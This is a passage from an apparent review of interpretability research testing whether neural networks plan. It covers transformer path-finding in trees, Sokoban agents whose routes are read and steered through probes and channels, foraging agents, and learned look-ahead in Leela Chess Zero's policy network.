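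This method can climb at most five links, because the first layer only prepares the information. For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores these partial routes at positions it no longer needs, such as those of commas. If the final position holds B → C → G and another position holds A → E → B, the last layers can join them at B to give A → E → B → C → G. The network builds the extra routes before it reaches the goal in its input, so they run backward but can't have started from the goal.

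When neither method reaches far enough, the network guesses the next step using a rule of thumb. Its last two layers look one step ahead and favour children of the current node that have children of their own, which rules out dead ends and often leaves only one option. The network therefore combines backward search, partial routes from arbitrary nodes and this forward rule of thumb, and the length of the path determines which of them matters.

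Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with *causal scrubbing*. If the head in layer 3 only supplies the node two links above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node there. They swapped head outputs between trees that matched in this way, and the network kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five links. On longer paths, swaps in the last two layers led to confident mistakes, which fits the evidence that those layers also have other functions.

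A further test used activation patching to replace the stored partial routes with routes from other trees. This had no effect on paths of up to four links, very little effect at five, and a large effect on longer ones. These tests are much stronger than a probe alone because they check what each part contributes and when the network depends on it.

The task required very little searching, though. Every node in a tree has only one parent, so a network that climbs from the goal never has to choose between routes. The result is good evidence that the network works out a route backward, but not that it compares alternatives. The detailed analysis also covered only inputs that listed the links from the tips upward, although the links were in random order during training.

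### What training can teach

In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that even a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent can learn to find paths in trees. The network in the proof first writes the path from the goal to the root, then writes it in reverse. One attention head finds the next node, and the other tracks which stage the network has reached. The method also works on trees not in the training data.

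Brinkmann's network needed several layers because it had to find each step before writing anything. Yang and colleagues' network needs only one layer because it writes down the intermediate steps and uses them as input. Its training examples already run from the goal to the root, so the proof shows that a transformer can learn backward search from demonstrations, not that it would discover the method without them.

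Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove a similar result for search in the other direction. They study networks of one-way links with loops and dead ends because, they note, trees largely remove the need for search. Their transformer learns *depth-first search*, which follows one branch from the start and backs up when it gets stuck. Two layers are enough if the transformer writes out its moves, although the proof fixes the first layer in advance and trains only part of the second. The training examples again demonstrate the search direction that the transformer learns.

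Ma and Sojoudi also show that a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, can check before each move whether the goal lies within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 9 steps for six layers and 33 for eight. This result shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

In practice, training often fails to produce a search procedure. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on graphs with one-way links and no loops. The successful models stored a set of connected nodes at each node's position. They merged these sets from layer to layer, so the distance covered could double each time. In principle, each set could hold either the nodes that can be reached from that position or the nodes that lead to it, so finding the merging does not show whether the search runs forward from the start or backward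 from the goal. As the graphs grew, fewer training runs succeeded, and neither larger transformers nor letting them write out intermediate steps fixed this. All of these models were tiny compared with current language models, so the results may not apply to those.

A network may not learn to search backward from the goal even when doing so takes little computation. In the star-shaped task from *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, a network could find the correct arm by tracing it back from its end. But training supplies the correct earlier nodes, so the network learns to follow each link to the next node, which leaves too little training signal for the first step.

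Networks can also succeed at this task without searching in either direction. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues had transformers memorise one large star-shaped graph instead of reading a new one each time. The transformers then found paths to ends whose full paths they had never seen in training. The researchers found that the stored representations of nodes reflected their distances across the whole graph. A network could use these distances to pick the first node of the correct arm in one step, much as Pereira's mice might have stepped to whichever tower was nearest the goal. A tester who saw only that the number of arms made little difference might wrongly conclude that the network was searching backward.

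### Signs to look for in activations

The most useful sign of the search's direction is the order in which the steps become readable. For the path R → A → B → C → G, a tester can train probes on each layer to detect A, B and C, then check which parts of the input affect the early layers.

| How the network finds A | Order in which steps appear | Changes that affect the earliest steps |
|---|---|---|
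| Backward search | C, then B, then A | Links near the goal |
| Forward search | A and its alternatives, then B and its alternatives, then C | Links near the start |
| Search from both ends | A and C, then B | Links near either end |
| Merged sets | Growing sets of connected nodes at many positions at once | Links near each of those positions |
| Stored distances | A, without B or C first | None in the input, because the map is in the weights |

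The trees should be new and their labels random, or a probe may predict C simply because C usually comes before G. Saparov and colleagues also ran their analysis on an untrained network and found no sign of the merging method. This is a useful check that the analysis does not detect an algorithm in every network.

A tester should then change an intermediate step. Suppose the network has just copied C to the final position, and the tester replaces C with D, a node on a different branch from the root. If the network is searching backward, the next layers should find D's parent and continue towards the root, and the network should write the first step towards D. If it still writes A, it may have computed the route elsewhere, and C may have been only a by-product.

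Moving the goal within the input also helps. In a transformer that processes text from left to right, nothing computed at positions before the goal can depend on it. If the partial routes appear at those positions, as they did in Brinkmann's network, the network was computing routes for many possible goals. Putting the goal first would show whether the network then computes mainly routes that lead to it.

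## Testing for planned moves in Sokoban agents

Brinkmann and colleagues' transformer never had to reject a route, because a tree has only one path from the root to the goal. A Sokoban level has many routes, and some make it impossible to finish. The player pushes a box by walking into it and can't pull it back, so a box in a corner stays there for good. In the version researchers usually give agents, the open area is eight squares by eight, with four boxes and four targets. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target and 10 more for finishing the level. It therefore has an incentive to fill the nearest target first, even when a box there would block the way to another target many moves later. Memorised solutions don't help much, because a program generates the levels and researchers test the agent on new ones.

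In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the agent that most of this work studies. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent network whose memory has the same layout as the board. In the version that Bush and colleagues studied, each square has 32 numbers in each of three layers, and each update of a square draws mainly on the numbers there and in the eight squares around it. The network runs through all three layers three times before every move, and researchers call each pass a *tick*. It has no component built to predict the next board and no built-in search procedure. Bush and colleagues trained their agent with a model-free method for 250 million moves, and it then solved 97.3% of new levels.

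### What extra thinking time shows

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. Their agent coped with new levels, learned from relatively little data and played better with extra thinking time. Researchers give an agent thinking time by holding it still for the first few moves of a level while its network keeps running. An agent that only looked up a stored move for each board would not benefit. Taufeeque and colleagues report that showing a DRC agent the first board ten times improves its solve rate by 4.7%.

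*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studied the network that Taufeeque and colleagues later analyzed. It found that the benefit of extra thinking time emerged early in training, within the first 70 million moves. The benefit then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the agent had learned to solve those without extra time. The agent also often paused before acting, and its internal plan changed faster during these pauses.

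An agent doesn't need to plan to do better after a few idle moves at the start of a level. A recurrent network starts each level with an empty memory, so the idle moves may just give its activations time to settle. The extra time might also let it refine a rule of thumb about which pushes look safe.

Bush and colleagues designed levels that make the test more informative. Each has a corridor with a box and a target at the far end. Another target lies on the corridor's only entrance, and the agent starts next to a box beside that target. Pushing this box onto the target earns a point at once but seals the corridor, so the agent has to push the box out of the way instead. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without any thinking time. To solve at least half, it needed two thinking steps when the corridor was 10 squares long and three when it was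 14.

Slow signals probably don't explain this delay. Each layer can pass information one square in any direction, even through walls, and the network runs through nine layers per move, so information can cross the whole board within a single move. Since the delay grew with the length of the corridor, the computation probably follows the corridor square by square. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out what that computation is.

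### Reading routes from the agent's memory

Bush and colleagues first had to guess what the agent's plans might consist of. They chose two properties of each square. One is whether the agent will step onto it later in the level and, if so, from which direction. The other is whether the agent will push a box off it and, if so, which way. Each property has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

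The labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers ran it through 3,000 levels and worked out the labels afterwards. For example, if the agent pushes a box right along a row, from square 1 to a target on square 3, the box label at the start is "right" for squares 1 and 2 and "never" for square 3. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict the labels from the agent's activations, and tested the probes on 1,000 other levels.

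Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would be right most of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore used the *macro F1 score*. For each label, F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The macro score is the plain average over the five labels, and a perfect probe scores 1. The table gives averages calculated from their results for each label.

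| What the probe reads | Agent's steps | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the raw board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| A 3 × 3 patch of the raw board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| One square of the third layer | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| A 3 × 3 patch of the third layer | 0.90 | 0.94 |

A probe that reads 32 numbers at a single square can usually predict which way a box will leave that square, perhaps dozens of moves later. Adding the eight neighbouring squares improves the prediction only a little, so the agent seems to store each part of the route at the corresponding square.

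The raw board is a fairly easy baseline to beat, because a linear probe could not trace a route around walls even if it saw the whole board. Beating this baseline shows that the network has done some useful computation, but not that it has made a plan. An untrained network with the same design would be a good additional control.

The agent seems to store its plan as something like a map with arrows on it, rather than as a list of actions such as left, left, up, right. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the action one to ten moves ahead from a layer's activations for the whole board, and these probes did only slightly better than the baseline.

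### Watching plans form

Next, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five moves in each of 1,000 levels and applied the probes after each of the 15 ticks. The decoded arrows matched the agent's later behaviour steadily better over time. This match would also improve if the agent were settling on a bad route. But the agent solves more levels after thinking, so its plans probably do improve.

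The arrows also show plans changing. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, the arrows showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another level, the arrows led two boxes to the same target. One box could reach no other target, and the agent soon redirected the other.

Some tests used boards unlike any in training. The agent planned routes from boxes to targets even when the researchers removed its figure from the board, though it sometimes lost these plans after many moves. It also made plans for levels with five or six boxes.

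Adding or removing a wall during a level is a form of transition change. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across the agent's planned route, the agent found another route in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent switched in three examples and kept the old route in two. They suggest that the agent may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. A tester who only removed walls might wrongly conclude that the agent was following a habit.

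All these cases come from levels the researchers built by hand, with about five examples of each pattern. They show that the agent can revise a plan when it meets an obstacle or a conflict, but not how often it does.

### Steering the agent onto a longer route

If the arrows are the agent's plan, changing them should change its behaviour. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one, and 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. Left alone, it took the short way. They then changed its activations g at chosen squares:

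new g = g + w

Here w is the direction a probe learned for a given label. The researchers added the w for "never" along the shorter route and the w for the appropriate arrow at the start of the longer route. They stopped adding the arrow's w once the agent, or the box, had made the first move of the longer route. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by that route. As a control, they added directions of similar size from untrained probes.

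| Layer changed | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The third layer gives the clearest results, especially for boxes. For the agent's path, the success rate of random directions varied widely at that layer, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so some of them must have worked quite well. Disturbing the short path may be enough to send the agent the other way. Consistent with this, the success rate fell when the researchers left the short path alone and only added the arrow, and it fell more for agent paths than for box routes.

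In a further experiment, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels, similar to the corridor puzzles, that the agent could not solve without thinking time. They then added an arrow at the corridor's entrance, pointing toward the target, as if the agent already planned to walk through that square. The agent pushed the nearby box aside and solved levels it would otherwise have failed. This result is harder to explain as a disturbance, because random damage rarely makes an agent play better. The arrow also carried no information about the box, so the agent had to use one part of its plan to correct another.

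To see how this ability develops, Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. Copies whose routes were easier to decode also gained more from five thinking steps on 1,000 medium-difficulty levels. This is weak evidence by itself, because many abilities improve together during training. The copies whose decoded plans improved most *during* the thinking steps also tended to solve the most extra levels, which is stronger evidence.

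### How the network extends and drops routes

Probes show what the plan contains at each moment but not which computation changes it. To find that computation, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the weights of another DRC network, trained for 2 billion moves, and inspected all 96 of its channels by hand. Twenty channels mark where boxes will go, ten mark where the agent will go, and 29 combine several directions. These are the 59 *path channels* whose erasure hurt the agent so much in the ablation described earlier. A strong activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will move right, so researchers can read the plan without training a probe.

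Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both kinds when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the later push until the earlier one is over, then passes it to a short-term channel. Bush and colleagues' labels could not capture this, because they record only the next push from each square.

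Once we know what the channels represent, we can interpret many of the weights between them. In this kind of network, a *kernel* is a small grid of weights that determines how activations at neighbouring squares affect a square's next activation. Taufeeque and colleagues found *plan-extension kernels* that lengthen a route one square at a time, some forward from a box and others backward from a target.

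Suppose a box stands on square 1 of an empty row and its target is square 6, so the box has to be pushed right from squares 1 to 5. The network first marks a push beside each object, then fills the gap from both ends:

| Stage | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | → | | | | → |
| After one extension | → | → | | → | → |
| After two extensions | → | → | → | → | → |

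Other kernels let a route turn, for instance by passing activation from a "right" channel to a "down" channel. Their weights are smaller, so routes tend to run straight until a wall, box or target stops them by contributing negative activation. Together these weights are a partial model of the game, since they encode where a push leads and which pushes are impossible.

The same kernels drop bad routes by carrying negative activation back along them. In one large level, a route growing backward from the target hit a wall, turned, and hit a second wall. Negative activation then spread back from the second wall and weakened the route, and a route with a different turn, closer to the target, replaced it. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the activation at the second wall positive, the network kept the bad route and drew it straight through the wall.

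They repeated this intervention on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a square with negative activation. It prevented the fading 85.1% of the time in long-term channels and 48.9% of the time in short-term ones, where activations also fade for other reasons. These rates quantify something that Bush and colleagues could only illustrate.

If two routes for the same box remain, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at the square where the routes part, and only the strongest stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with two equally good routes. The network quickly settled on one route, but when they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both channels stayed active.

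The network therefore chooses between routes, but it doesn't seem to work out how long each one is. In one experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two unfinished routes in its memory. One was 13 squares long and the other 7, and each needed two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares instead, the network chose the shorter one. The network normally finds short routes because they connect sooner, so it doesn't need to represent their length. This is a limited form of the comparison described earlier, because the network selects a route by how soon and how strongly it connects.

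### What the weights add to the probes

The path channels give better control over the agent than probes do. Over 10,000 moves, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to make the agent take a different next action. Changing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a probe. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers explain that probes also rely on channels that merely correlate with the plan, so changing the network along a probe's direction partly misses the channels that affect it.

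Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers fix a failure. The network had trained on boards of 10 × 10 squares, including the outer wall. It could solve a zigzag level on boards up to 15 × 15 but failed on larger ones, because the activation faded as the route grew. The researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the memory by 1.2, after which the network solved the zigzag on boards up to 25 × 25 and a different level on a 40 × 40 board. Larger multipliers could make the plans chaotic. This is good evidence for their account of the mechanism, because they used it to explain the failure and find a change that mostly fixed it.

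Taufeeque and colleagues trained four further networks from different random starting points and found path channels and both forward and backward kernels in all of them. Most also showed mutual suppression. They labelled these networks' channels automatically and inspected the weights, which is less thorough than the interventions on the first network. Even in the first network, 21 channels have no clear meaning. They also do not explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no good reason.

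They also argue that the network is a real example of the learned optimiser that Hubinger and colleagues described. The network searches for routes and prefers the one that connects first, which differs slightly from the training reward, which penalises every move. The argument requires the activations to act as values. The activations determine which route the network takes, but none of the experiments varied how much reaching a target was worth.

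### Whether the results depend on the set-up

Researchers chose which properties the probes looked for, so the probes cannot find a kind of plan that nobody thought of. The path channels partly answer this objection, because Taufeeque and colleagues examined every channel and still found routes. Some evidence also comes from *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, in which AI research agents received a trained Sokoban agent and the general question of whether such agents plan, without access to the web or to Bush and colleagues' results. They recovered 75.8% of the original findings on average and often chose similar properties to probe. They did less well at steering and did not find that the agent searches from both ends. The original paper may have been in their models' training data, which would make the agreement weaker evidence.

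A more serious concern is that the DRC network's design suits Sokoban unusually well. Even before training, its memory has one cell for each square, and a convolutional kernel can move information to the next cell in one operation, much as a push moves a box to the next square. The network still has to learn what to store in those cells, but a network without this layout might never learn to plan this way.

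Bush and colleagues tested several other agents, including a DRC agent with one layer and nine ticks per move and another with nine layers and one tick. The nine-layer agent is much closer to an ordinary recurrent network. The single-layer agent solved 84.9% of new levels, and the nine-layer agent solved 94.2%. With five thinking steps, they solved 0.8% and 5.3% more of the medium-difficulty levels, respectively. In both agents, the researchers could read future moves with probes and change the route by steering, although the nine-layer agent needed directions four times as strong.

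They also trained a ResNet, a network with no memory between moves, and found that its plan developed from layer to layer. The probes were most accurate for box pushes at around the 10th of its 24 blocks and for the agent's own steps at around the 16th, which suggests that it plans the box pushes first. Steering worked best in the first block, even though the probes were less accurate there, so the layer where a plan is easiest to read may not be the best one for changing it.

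Bush and colleagues got weaker results when they trained a DRC agent on a small version of Pac-Man. They found little sign of the movement property that had worked in Sokoban. After some experimentation, they found that probes could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 moves. The decoded paths often led to a pill or to a ghost that the agent could eat. But trying several properties raises the chance that one works by luck, and they report no steering for this agent.

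All these networks preserve the layout of the board, so testing them can't settle the concern about the design. Brinkmann and colleagues' transformer works out routes without preserving a layout, but it learned from solved examples, not from reward. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that it remains open whether a more general network can learn to plan from reward alone.

### Agents that forage in open country

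*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studied agents whose memory is not laid out like a map. The environment, ForageWorld, is a 96 × 96 grid, and the agent sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it. It has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Food runs out where the agent eats, so it has to leave and come back later. The agents were recurrent networks trained with model-free reinforcement learning, and the researchers tested them in new arenas with their weights frozen.

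The agents first explored in widening loops, then returned to food patches by fairly direct routes. To see what influenced these returns, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the agents' choice of patch 50 moves before they ate there. Agents preferred patches that they had visited recently and where they had seen more food, eaten less often and met fewer predators. Agents without recurrent memory performed much worse.

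These methods can show which past experiences predict a choice, even if nobody understands the agent's internal design. But they can't show that the agent compares patches by working out what would happen at each. It might instead have learned a response to each combination of memories, such as heading back towards food if no predator appeared there.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained linear decoders on the network's activations. The decoders could predict the agent's position relative to its starting point up to 50 to 100 moves into the past or future, which the researchers take as a sign of long-range planning. A simpler explanation is that a decoder can make a reasonable guess about where the agent will be later from where it is now. An agent near the eastern edge of the arena can't go much further east, and these agents often return to their starting point. The result therefore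 shows only that information about the future is present in the activations.

The agents' position code did not arise from the survival reward alone. The main agents also had a training objective that rewarded accurate estimates of their own position. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed it, the decoders did no better than chance, and the agents performed worse in large arenas.

ForageWorld would suit the stronger tests. A tester could let an agent find a patch of food and a lake, then fill its stomach just before it chooses where to go. An agent that considers how much food is worth to it now should head for the lake. But hunger is part of the agent's input, so a habit triggered by hunger level could lead to the same choice. The tester should therefore also block the direct route to the lake and record the agent's first detour.

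## Testing for look-ahead in chess networks

Researchers trained the Sokoban and foraging agents to study them, but Leela Chess Zero is a working chess engine, among the strongest in the world, and it faces an opponent who answers every move. The engine combines a transformer with a search. The transformer takes the board position as input, gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win. The search uses these outputs to explore thousands of possible continuations, and the engine plays the move that the search visited most often.

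The full engine plans, because its programmers built search into it. It is less clear what its transformer, called the *policy network*, does without the search. The network chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers, without trying out moves on a board. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that a program using a slightly smaller version of the network, with no search, reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. That is far better than most amateurs, although such ratings depend heavily on the opponents. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) points out that another network without search scored 2895 against people online but 2299 in a tournament of engines.

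A network could play this well without looking ahead. Leela's network trains on games in which the search chose the moves, and it learns to match the share of visits the search gave each move. It may therefore reproduce the results of look-ahead without doing any, much as a person can play a memorised opening. There are too many positions to memorise, but the network might have learned thousands of rules about the current board, such as the typical shape of a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once.

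One way to test a chess network is to give it unfamiliar positions. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes testing a chess transformer on games with shuffled starting positions and on Horde, a variant that changes Black's objective. Such games can show whether the network relies on memorised openings, but it could still choose good moves without looking ahead by using rules that work from any starting position, such as a rule about forks. To tell such rules from look-ahead, researchers have to examine the network's activations.

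### Choosing positions that need look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has one winning move and a recorded best line for both players. They count each player's turn as a separate move, so the opponent's reply is the second move and the first player's next turn is the third.

Many puzzles can be solved with simple rules, so the researchers used a much smaller and weaker network to filter these out. They dropped every puzzle in which this network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves. They also dropped puzzles that Leela's network failed, because they saw no reason to expect a network that had missed the correct line to represent it internally. Finally, they kept only puzzles in which the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

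In one test position, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it. White's rook then checkmates on h4. A network that looks ahead should have information about h4 when it chooses the knight move, and that information should affect the choice. This information is easy to look for because Leela's network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

### Patching one square at a time

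For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made one small change to the board, such as removing a pawn. They looked for changes that stopped Leela's network from choosing the correct move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then patched activations from the altered board into a run on the original puzzle, one square and one layer at a time.

They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. Patching the third move's target square (h4 in the example) at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's target and the square they had altered, lowered the log odds by only 0.55, which would take a move from 50% to 37%.

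The important square also changes across layers, from the altered square in early layers to the third move's target in middle layers and the first move's target in late layers. This suggests that the network passes information about the third move to the first move's target square, where it uses that information to choose the current move.

Jenner and colleagues found an attention head, L12H12, that seems to carry some of this information. The head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, each controlling how much information one square takes from another. When they zeroed the weight from the third move's target square to the first move's target square, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, zeroing the single weight lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so it can be only part of the mechanism.

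Other heads mostly link squares that a particular piece could move between, and the researchers identified 29 such heads for rooks. When the third move was a rook move, they stopped these heads from carrying information out of the move's target square, except back to the square the rook would come from. They did the same with knights and bishops. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to use information about what a piece would do on a square it has not yet reached.

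Finally, the researchers trained a probe to predict the third move from the network's activations, given the first move's target square. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. A probe on the weaker trained network would have been a stricter comparison, because it would show how well simple chess knowledge predicts the third move.

Together these results are strong evidence of look-ahead, but they do not establish how the network gets its information about the third move. It may follow the line step by step, or it may have a rule that a sacrifice on g6 is good when it lures away a pawn and a rook can reach h4. The piece-head experiment is the hardest to explain by such a rule, but a detailed enough rule could still explain it.

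Jenner and colleagues also state that they studied a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines. In 83% of their puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the first move's target square, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles, where the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than the other 4,095 combined.

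### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh move is the player's fourth, so finding it would mean following three replies by the opponent.

The evidence for look-ahead weakens quickly for later moves. The effect of patching the fifth move's target square ranged from strong, in puzzles where the opponent had captured on both of the squares the player had just moved to, to almost none, in puzzles where the fifth move was itself a recapture. For the seventh move, patching had a small effect and a probe did only slightly better than one on an untrained network, so the evidence that the network looks seven moves ahead is weak.

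L12H12 responded to the same arrangement of captures whether it came at moves one to three or three to five. A network that looks ahead would benefit from a step it can reuse at different depths, but a general detector for sacrifices would respond in much the same way. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Cruz also tested whether the network considers alternatives. This required puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves at least 30% probability and was confident about how each line would continue. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met all the conditions, and the four groups in the published results contain 36 to 111 puzzles each. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely.

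We would expect this result if the network compares the two lines, but part of the effect is arithmetic. Suppose moves A and B each have 45% probability and all other moves share 10%. If patching halves the weight of B, the probabilities still have to add up to 100%, so A rises to 45 / 77.5, or 58%, even though its own weight hasn't changed. The result therefore shows that B's score depends on a square that matters later in B's line. If A's score depends on its own line in the same way, choosing the higher score is a simple kind of comparison. The evidence is suggestive at best, because there are so few puzzles and all of them are unusual.

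*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study of a newer Leela network, fits the idea of separate scores. The researchers identified the 100 features with the most influence on each of the network's two highest-scoring moves. In random positions from real games, the two sets overlapped by 7.05% on average. Some separation is inevitable, because the network's output step calculates each move's score from the squares where that move starts and ends. The low overlap is therefore weak evidence that the network works out where each move leads.

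### Reading a move from every layer

The studies so far looked mainly at puzzles that the network solves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined what happens inside the network when it fails to solve one. They used the *logit lens*, which applies a network's output step to the activations of an earlier layer. This gives the move the network would choose if the later layers added nothing.

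Leela's network rescales its activations within every layer, so the researchers could not pass a middle layer's activations straight to the output. Instead, they kept the rescaling in the later layers and set everything else those layers contribute to zero. The method involves no training, which helps because a decoder trained to match the network's final move would tend to hide the disagreements between layers that the researchers wanted to find.

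The readings were checked by having the layers play chess against each other. With the layers numbered from 0 to 14, layer 5 reached a rating of 993, layer 10 reached 1082, layer 13 reached 1670, and the full network reached 2268. The middle layers therefore play poorly, but their moves are far from random.

In one puzzle, Black wins by sacrificing a knight. The readings change several times on the way to the right answer:

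| Layer | Highest-ranked move | Probability of the knight sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Queen captures on e5 | 0.1% |
| 3 | Queen captures on d2 | 8% |
| 6 | Knight sacrifice | 27% |
| 9 | Queen check that loses the queen | 19% |
| 12 | Rook to h6 | 28% |
| 13 | Knight sacrifice | 49% |
| 14 (output) | Knight sacrifice | 88% |

Each of these readings shows only which move the information gathered so far would favour. They don't show that the network considers the moves one after another, as a person might.

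### Solutions that the network finds and then overrides

In many puzzles the correct move ranks first at an intermediate layer and then drops in rank. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 of these *forgotten puzzles*, and 23,601 that the network solved, using filters much like those of Jenner and colleagues. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of them.

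With so many layers to read, the correct move will sometimes rank first by chance. To check whether look-ahead explained the ranking, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square again had an unusually large influence. In 85.9% of the puzzles suited to this test, patching that square had more effect than 95% of patches to random squares.

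They then took 2,068 puzzles that passed this test and in which the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the single link in L12H12 removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the other links in that head. Cutting a similar link in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%. Information can also travel by other routes, so these are minimum figures. The results show that look-ahead helped produce many of the forgotten solutions, but some may have come from simpler rules.

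| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for the third move | 79% | 90% |
| Network's estimate of its chance of winning, before the correct move | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| The same estimate after the correct move | 75.6% | 88.6% |
| Share of visits the training search gives the correct move | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Full engine plays the correct move with a search of 8 positions | 53.7% | 99.98% |
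| Full engine plays the correct move with a search of 2,048 positions | 99.1% | 100% |

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that look-ahead works normally in the forgotten puzzles. The network's low estimate of winning before the correct move seems to count against this, since a network that had worked out a winning line should expect to win. They explain that the estimate reflects the moves the network is likely to play, and the network gives the correct move little probability. Averaging the estimates after every legal move, weighted by each move's probability, gave 23.0%, close to the 21.6% in the table. The explanation is plausible, but it means that "finding the solution" here is ranking the correct move first for a while, not recognising that the position is won.

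The training objective doesn't explain these mistakes either. The search that generates Leela's training data would have put nearly all its weight on the correct move in these positions, so training on them would have taught the network to play it.

### Steering against safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a general preference for safe moves. An older version of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, has evaluation formulas that score features such as king safety and the threats each side faces. The researchers used these formulas to calculate how much each layer's favoured moves would change the scores. The late layers gave more weight to safety and less to attack.

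They then steered the network by adding a direction to the activations at layer 13 that lowered the priority it gave to reducing the opponent's threats. They chose the direction and strength using a general set of 10,000 puzzles. With that setting fixed, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside that set. On the general set, the share solved rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, as the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Random directions helped much less.

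This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the failures. It is weaker evidence that steering works only by releasing solutions the network had already found, because the same steering also solved 34.4% of the general-set puzzles that no layer had solved. Winning moves in puzzles are usually checks, captures or sacrifices, so any push towards aggressive play should help. Sandmann and colleagues tested this explanation and found that it accounts for part of the effect, but the directions for threats still worked better than it predicts. They acknowledge they cannot say how the network implements the preference.

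Lin and colleagues traced a similar failure in one position, where their network gave an immediate checkmate with the queen a probability of 28.8%, below a pawn capture at 35.8%. When they ablated a feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, the probability of the checkmate rose to 90.6%. The pawn plays no part in the checkmate, and they concluded that the network was giving too much weight to defence. This is only one position, but the intervention was much narrower than a general push towards attack.

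### What testers should do differently

A network can contain a look-ahead mechanism that does not decide its action. In the forgotten puzzles, a tester who knew only the results from L12H12 would predict the correct move, but the network plays a wrong one. A wrong move therefore does not show that the mechanism is absent. Jenner and colleagues had a sensible reason for leaving out the puzzles that the network failed, but the network still represented the correct line in many of them. The language model that Guo and colleagues tested on household tasks had a similar gap. Its activations encoded the consequences of actions, but it still chose badly.

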